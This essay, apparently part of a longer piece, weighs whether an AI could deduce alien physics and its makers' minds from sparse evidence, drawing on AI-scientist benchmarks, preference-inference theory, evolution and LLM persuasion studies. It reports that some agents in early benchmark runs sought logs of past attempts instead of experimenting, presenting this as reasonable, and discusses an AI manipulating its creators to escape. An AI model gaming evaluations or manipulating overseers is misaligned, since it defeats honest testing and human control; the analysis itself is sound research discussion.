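Researchers can test whether an AI system could deduce the laws of another universe by writing a small virtual one and letting the system investigate it. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, did this with a system named Albert. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had three to six instruments and about five rules unlike those on Earth.

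Albert is a set of language-model agents that take turns. One makes the first observations. A second then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. A fifth summarises the records when they grow too long. The cycle repeats until the agent in charge submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result.

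| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Physics, ecology, genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

The chemistry result is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat laws they have read about, but the scoring was generous. A system that found all five rules in 30% of its runs would have about a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules, so a theory with five true rules and ten false ones would have scored full marks, although someone using it would often go wrong. ARIA has sensibly kept the rules secret so that future models can't learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how far the worlds depart from ours.

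In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. This was a reasonable way to investigate, since old logs are good evidence. ARIA then isolated each run.

NewtonBench, a 2025 benchmark, makes it easier to see how far its laws are from known physics, because each of its 324 tasks, across 12 areas of physics, uses an altered version of a real law. The models can run experiments. The best models often found the altered law in simple systems but did much worse in more complicated ones, and even a little noise in the measurements hurt their results. Letting stronger models write code sometimes made them settle too early on a formula that was nearly right. ARIA likewise found that being able to write code did little by itself to help in a separate test, where Albert had to design a material from 40 ingredients.

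These systems could all intervene, but a reasoner with a webcam can only watch. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested something closer to the webcam case by giving language models examples from artificial languages with randomly chosen rules. The models did worse than simple statistical methods. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is little evidence of what current systems can do.

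A better test of Nick's question would give a system only a recording of an invented world. The testers would choose the laws by a published random procedure, so they could not favour easy ones, and would count false rules against the system. They would let a second copy experiment, to measure how much the recording alone leaves out. They would build some worlds by changing a constant, some by changing the form of a force, and some from rules with no counterpart in our physics. If the scores fell sharply in the last group, the reader who complained in 2008 that such reasoners mostly vary the physics they already know would have been right.

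## How many psychologies the same evidence allows

Readers of *That Alien Message* also disagreed about how much a video could reveal about the mind of whoever made it. The humans in the story escape by manipulating the aliens, so they need to understand the aliens' psychology as well as their physics.

### The exchange between Nick and Marcello

Nick doubted that an AI could learn how its makers think from footage of a falling rock. He thought the problem was "uncorrelation" rather than a shortage of data, because any number of alien species seemed about as likely as humans to have filmed it. If so, the likelihood ratio between any two of those species is about one, however much data the video contains. Yudkowsky had already accepted that uncorrelated data are useless, so Nick was disputing only whether the footage correlates with the minds of those who filmed it. He still wouldn't run the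 experiment unless he had proved it safe or the world was about to end anyway.

Marcello answered that the video does contain clues, such as the planet's gravity, the light and the three colours the camera records. He thought these would tell the AI "a lot about our psychology".

Nick replied that such clues narrow the possibilities somewhat but "still radically underdetermine manipulation strategies", even if the makers are known to breathe oxygen and see in three colours.

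Life on Earth supports the view that the same evidence allows many psychologies. Honeybees, baboons and humans all breathe oxygen, have three kinds of colour receptor and live under the same gravity, yet nobody would try to influence all three in the same way. In Marcello's defence, the video required a camera, which bees and baboons don't build. Whoever made the video can probably pass on technical knowledge and cooperate on long projects, and this is better evidence about their minds than the strength of gravity is. Marcello listed the camera's structure as a clue but didn't mention the fact that someone had built it.

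Another commenter took a position between the two, suggesting that an AI that had deduced its makers' physics might form "proto-hypotheses" about their minds and could refine them by considering what the makers chose to show it. But the AI would need more direct data, such as answers to questions, to make these hypotheses precise enough for manipulation. The commenter thought internet access would supply everything it needed.

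In Yudkowsky's story, the humans guess from the frames that the aliens evolved asexually, because this seems the most likely way for such slow-witted creatures to have built a technological civilisation. A commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation* objected that nobody could deduce how a creature with two extra dimensions reproduces from a video of it touching a rock. The objection seems right, since slow thinkers might also build a civilisation by living for a very long time. But the humans also talk to the aliens for about thirty alien minutes, which gives them more than three million years to study the replies. So even in the story, the manipulation depends on conversation as well as video.

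### One behaviour, three minds

Suppose a reasoner knew what a creature would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any video could show. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the reasoner still couldn't work out what the creature wants, even if it favoured simple explanations.

They describe an agent in two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent values it. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, the complete list of what the agent does in each situation:

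p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's policy π has to work out both p and the reward function R, but many pairs of p and R give the same π.

For example, imagine a creature that always takes a red berry when someone offers it a red one and a blue one.

| Explanation | Value of red | Value of blue | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
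| Rational, with goal R | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever it values most |
| Perfectly anti-rational, with goal −R | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever it values least |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "take red" |

All three agents take the red berry every time. The same construction works for any behaviour. If a reward function gives one point for whatever the agent does in each situation and none for anything else, a rational agent with that reward function will behave exactly as observed. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives the anti-rational version. The goalless version contains the policy as a rule.

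A simplicity prior does not rule out the stranger explanations. The shortest description of a planner and reward function that fit the behaviour is enough to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the shortest possible explanation. The true pair and its opposite also have nearly the same length, because converting one into the other takes only two changes of sign. The theorem gives no reason to expect that any small remaining difference favours the true pair.

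Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that a sensible person's explanation of human behaviour is much longer than these artificial ones, because it has to specify how far people depart from rationality in each kind of decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation must separate the part of each bid that reflects what the person wants from the part that reflects the bias. People from different cultures draw this distinction differently, and one person may change their mind about it. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right about the lengths, a simplicity prior strongly favours the artificial explanations.

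These comparisons depend on the programming language, as the complexity of physical laws does. The theorem applies only to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

The theorem gives Nick less support than it seems to. The three agents in the table respond identically to every offer, threat and argument, because they share a policy that specifies those responses. A manipulator who knew the policy could therefore ignore what the agent really wanted. A helper would need to know, since the first explanation favours giving the agent red berries, the second blue, and the third neither. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, without assumptions about rationality, a helper can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible helper. Nick's problem arises before the theorem applies, because a reasoner with only a video of a rock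 doesn't know the policy.

### Assumptions that would narrow the choice

People judge each other's wishes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and how rational others are, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. An AI with the same assumptions could make the same judgments.

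The most common assumption in machine learning is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action grows with its value:

probability of an action ∝ e^(value)

If red berries are worth one unit more than blue to the creature, it takes red about 73% of the time; if they are worth two units more, about 88%. The observer can then infer the strength of a preference from how often the creature acts on it. This assumption about how the creature chooses rules out anti-rational and goalless agents from the start.

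Noisy rationality fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. It makes a smoker who wants to quit but buys a packet every morning look like someone who strongly wants to smoke. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues built models that allow for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer them together with the person's preferences. This works better where the models include the right biases, but someone has to decide which tendencies count as biases.

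Another proposal is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of a limited brain in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not. Many people use contraception, for example.

Natural selection can't distinguish between the three berry-eaters because it acts on what animals do. An animal that wanted to starve but always chose wrongly would eat as well as one that wanted to live. Selection can still narrow down the likely behaviours, as Nick's exception requires.

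### What evolution predicts about minds

Nick gave strong evolutionary convergence a "not negligible" probability. If evolution nearly always produced the same kind of mind, a reasoner could infer a great deal about the video's makers just from knowing that they evolved.

In *Darwin's aliens* (2017), Levin, Scott and colleagues worked out what evolutionary theory predicts about life on any planet. Natural selection occurs wherever things reproduce, vary, pass on their variations, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. It doesn't require DNA or a planet like Earth. It is the only known process that produces apparent design without a designer. Aliens capable of making a video must therefore have evolved by natural selection or been designed by something that did.

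Levin and colleagues also predict how complex aliens would be organised. On Earth, complexity has increased through a few major transitions, in which individuals that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger individual. Genes joined into genomes, single cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. Such a transition requires the parts to have almost no conflicting interests. The cells of a human body all descend from one fertilised egg, so a skin cell's genes reach the next generation through the body's eggs or sperm. A termite worker shares as many genes, on average, with a sibling as with its own offspring, so it can pass on its genes just as well by helping its mother reproduce.

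Complex aliens should therefore consist of smaller units that once lived independently, with something to keep the units' interests aligned. From this, a reasoner might expect members of a colony of clones to sacrifice themselves readily, and less closely related creatures to compete and bargain more. But humans and termites both fit the general prediction, so the reasoner couldn't use it to tell which kind of creature had made the video. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that natural selection doesn't determine a specific course of evolution. They see no theoretical reason why aliens couldn't be made of silicon and have no eyes.

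Life on Earth is better evidence for some alien traits than for others. Eye-like organs have evolved at least 40 times, so it wouldn't be surprising if the aliens could see. Problem-solving has also evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses are both good at it, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago. But crows form long-lasting pairs, while most octopuses live alone and die soon after breeding. An observer couldn't tell from puzzle-solving ability alone which animal had a mate to care about.

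Lineweaver and Chopra (2012) apply a stricter standard in *What Can Life on Earth Tell Us About Life in the Universe?* They think the best guesses about alien life are features that all life on Earth shares. They regard major transitions as less secure because claims about them rest on subjective ideas of what is fit everywhere. By this standard, a reasoner could say almost nothing about alien minds, since it could only predict features that bacteria also have.

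*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) used the dates of evolutionary transitions on Earth to estimate how long they usually take. In its simplified model, the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This suggests that evolution does not reliably lead to intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about whether the few species that become intelligent resemble one another, which is what matters when inferring the psychology of a video's makers, since the video already shows that they exist.

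In 1985 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that aliens would probably arrive at some of the same useful ideas as humans, including arithmetic, because every intelligent creature has limited time, space and materials. Astronomers relied on a similar hope in 1974, when Frank Drake and colleagues sent a message of 1,679 bits from the Arecibo radio telescope. They chose that number because it is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so the only rectangular picture the bits can form is 23 cells by 73.

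Whyte challenges this method in *Mathematical SETIbacks*, arguing that mathematical concepts have "open texture", meaning that their definitions don't settle every possible case. Recipients could avoid this difficulty by trying every row length until a picture appeared. But even if Minsky is right, shared arithmetic wouldn't reveal what the aliens want or whom they trust. The theory of evolution implies that some minds are more likely than others, but the convergence it predicts is too weak to answer Nick.

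### Predicting individual people

A reasoner with internet access would be much better placed, because it could read what people have written about themselves. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of such text, and researchers have measured how well these models predict particular people.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of more than 1,000 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to measure their consistency. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) gives the number of participants as 1,052 and reports that the simulations matched their answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants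 matched their own earlier answers.

This sounds like a detailed picture of each person, but much of the accuracy requires very little personal information. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives scores for interview-based simulations on the same scale, where 1 means as accurate as the person's own second set of answers:

| Information given to the model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | Social survey | 0.74 |
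| Interview | Social survey | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | Social survey | 0.86 |
| Personal self-reports | Economic games | 0.66 |

On the survey, the score with a two-hour interview was only 0.09 higher than with a few facts such as age and sex. The score was lower for economic games, in which people make choices instead of stating opinions. This lower score matters because a manipulator needs to predict what people will do.

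A second project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulations based on these answers were 71.7% accurate on average, or about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a less favourable result for questions unlike those the model had seen answered. On a scale where 1 is perfect, simulations with a person's full data scored 0.748, those with only demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The simulations' answers correlated with the real people's at about 0.2 on average, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. The full data improved this correlation over demographic details alone, but barely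 made the answers more accurate.

These results suggest that the models know much more about people in general than about any particular person. A reasoner trying to predict the makers of a video has neither kind of knowledge. General knowledge of people can take a lot of data to acquire. Researchers trained the psychological model Centaur on about ten million choices by more than 60,000 people, and it predicts the choices of new participants, and of people in some new experiments, better than earlier models did.

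The experiments measure what current models can infer from these answers, and a superintelligence might infer far more. A predictor's accuracy can also exceed people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Suppose someone gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their answers on any two occasions agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor who always chose their usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

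### Persuading them

Nick was concerned with manipulation, and a reasoner might be able to influence people even if it can't predict them well individually. Large experiments have tested how much knowing personal information about people helps with political persuasion.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the average condition, the conversation moved their ratings about 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for.

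The researchers tested three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The other two used this information in training, along with nine other details such as age, gender and party. On average, personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than a twentieth of the average effect, and no version added more than one point.

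Knowing the listener may still help. The models could also learn about people from their replies, so the experiment measured only what the extra information added to a conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Part of that difference may come from the models adapting to what people said, which would support the commenter who stressed the value of asking questions. But the conversations also contained more material, so the comparison can't show how much adapting contributed.

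*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. They had a statistically significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. Of 14 characteristics, only people's initial opinion and how much they already knew about the issue clearly changed the size of that advantage.

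A manipulation strategy can work on many different people, in which case the manipulator needn't know which of them it is talking to. This weakens Nick's inference that if many psychologies fit the evidence, the right strategy must be uncertain too. In *That Alien Message*, the humans need only one alien to mix the vials.

However, everyone in these experiments was human and shared a language with the models, which had learned from human writing. The results show that differences between people matter little to a persuader who already knows a lot about people, but the same approach might not work on an unknown species.

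The models were also far from controlling people's opinions. When the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again, a median of ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the model raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

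Smaller studies of personal information have produced conflicting results. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively than human opponents when it had demographic details about the listener. Without those details, its advantage was not statistically significant. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) lists this among the studies in favour of tailoring, but notes that other large studies found little benefit over a good general message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes the findings as conflicting. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly used personalisation, so most of the evidence is recent.

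Guessing wrongly about a person can be worse than not guessing at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both studies, while appeals written for the recipient raised more than general ones in only one. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people and a fictional scenario, relating a message to the recipient's interests, on its own, made it less persuasive. A reasoner that guessed its makers' psychology from a video would face the same risk and be much more likely to guess wrong.

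Longer contact may matter more than a detailed profile. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a language model every day for five days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile from a long questionnaire, and some had neither. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated conversations than on personalisation. Personalisation did change how people shared information and sought advice. The study didn't measure how far a model could change someone's mind.

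### Testing the guesses

Researchers could test Nick's claim by letting creatures evolve separately in thousands of simulated worlds, with enough social life for them to trade and signal to one another. An AI system would study most of these worlds in full. For each of the rest, it would see only a recording of a falling object and some facts about the creatures' senses, then predict how the creatures would respond to various offers. The researchers would score the predictions in bits and compare them with predictions based on the average of all the worlds the system had studied.

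If the average alone predicted the creatures in new worlds well, evolution would have converged, at least in the simulation. If the average did badly but the recording improved the predictions a lot, Marcello would be right that physical clues reveal psychology. If neither helped much, that would support Nick. The simulated creatures would be far simpler than anything that could build a camera, so the result would only partly apply to intelligent species. Finding even one intelligent species that evolved independently of life on Earth would be better evidence.

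A test with real animals is possible sooner. Researchers could train a system on text that excludes everything about octopuses, then give it an octopus's anatomy, senses and habitat. They would ask the system how an octopus treats its young, whether it lives in groups and how it responds to a stranger. They would repeat the test with many other animals so that a few lucky guesses didn't decide the result.

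For people, the most useful experiment would add information in stages. A system would first see only a photograph of someone's room, then learn their age and occupation, then read an interview. At each stage it would predict real decisions the person had not yet made, such as how to divide money with a stranger. The scores would show how many bits each kind of evidence adds about an individual to what the system already knows about people in general. No such test could reveal what someone ultimately wants without further assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations predict exactly the same decisions.
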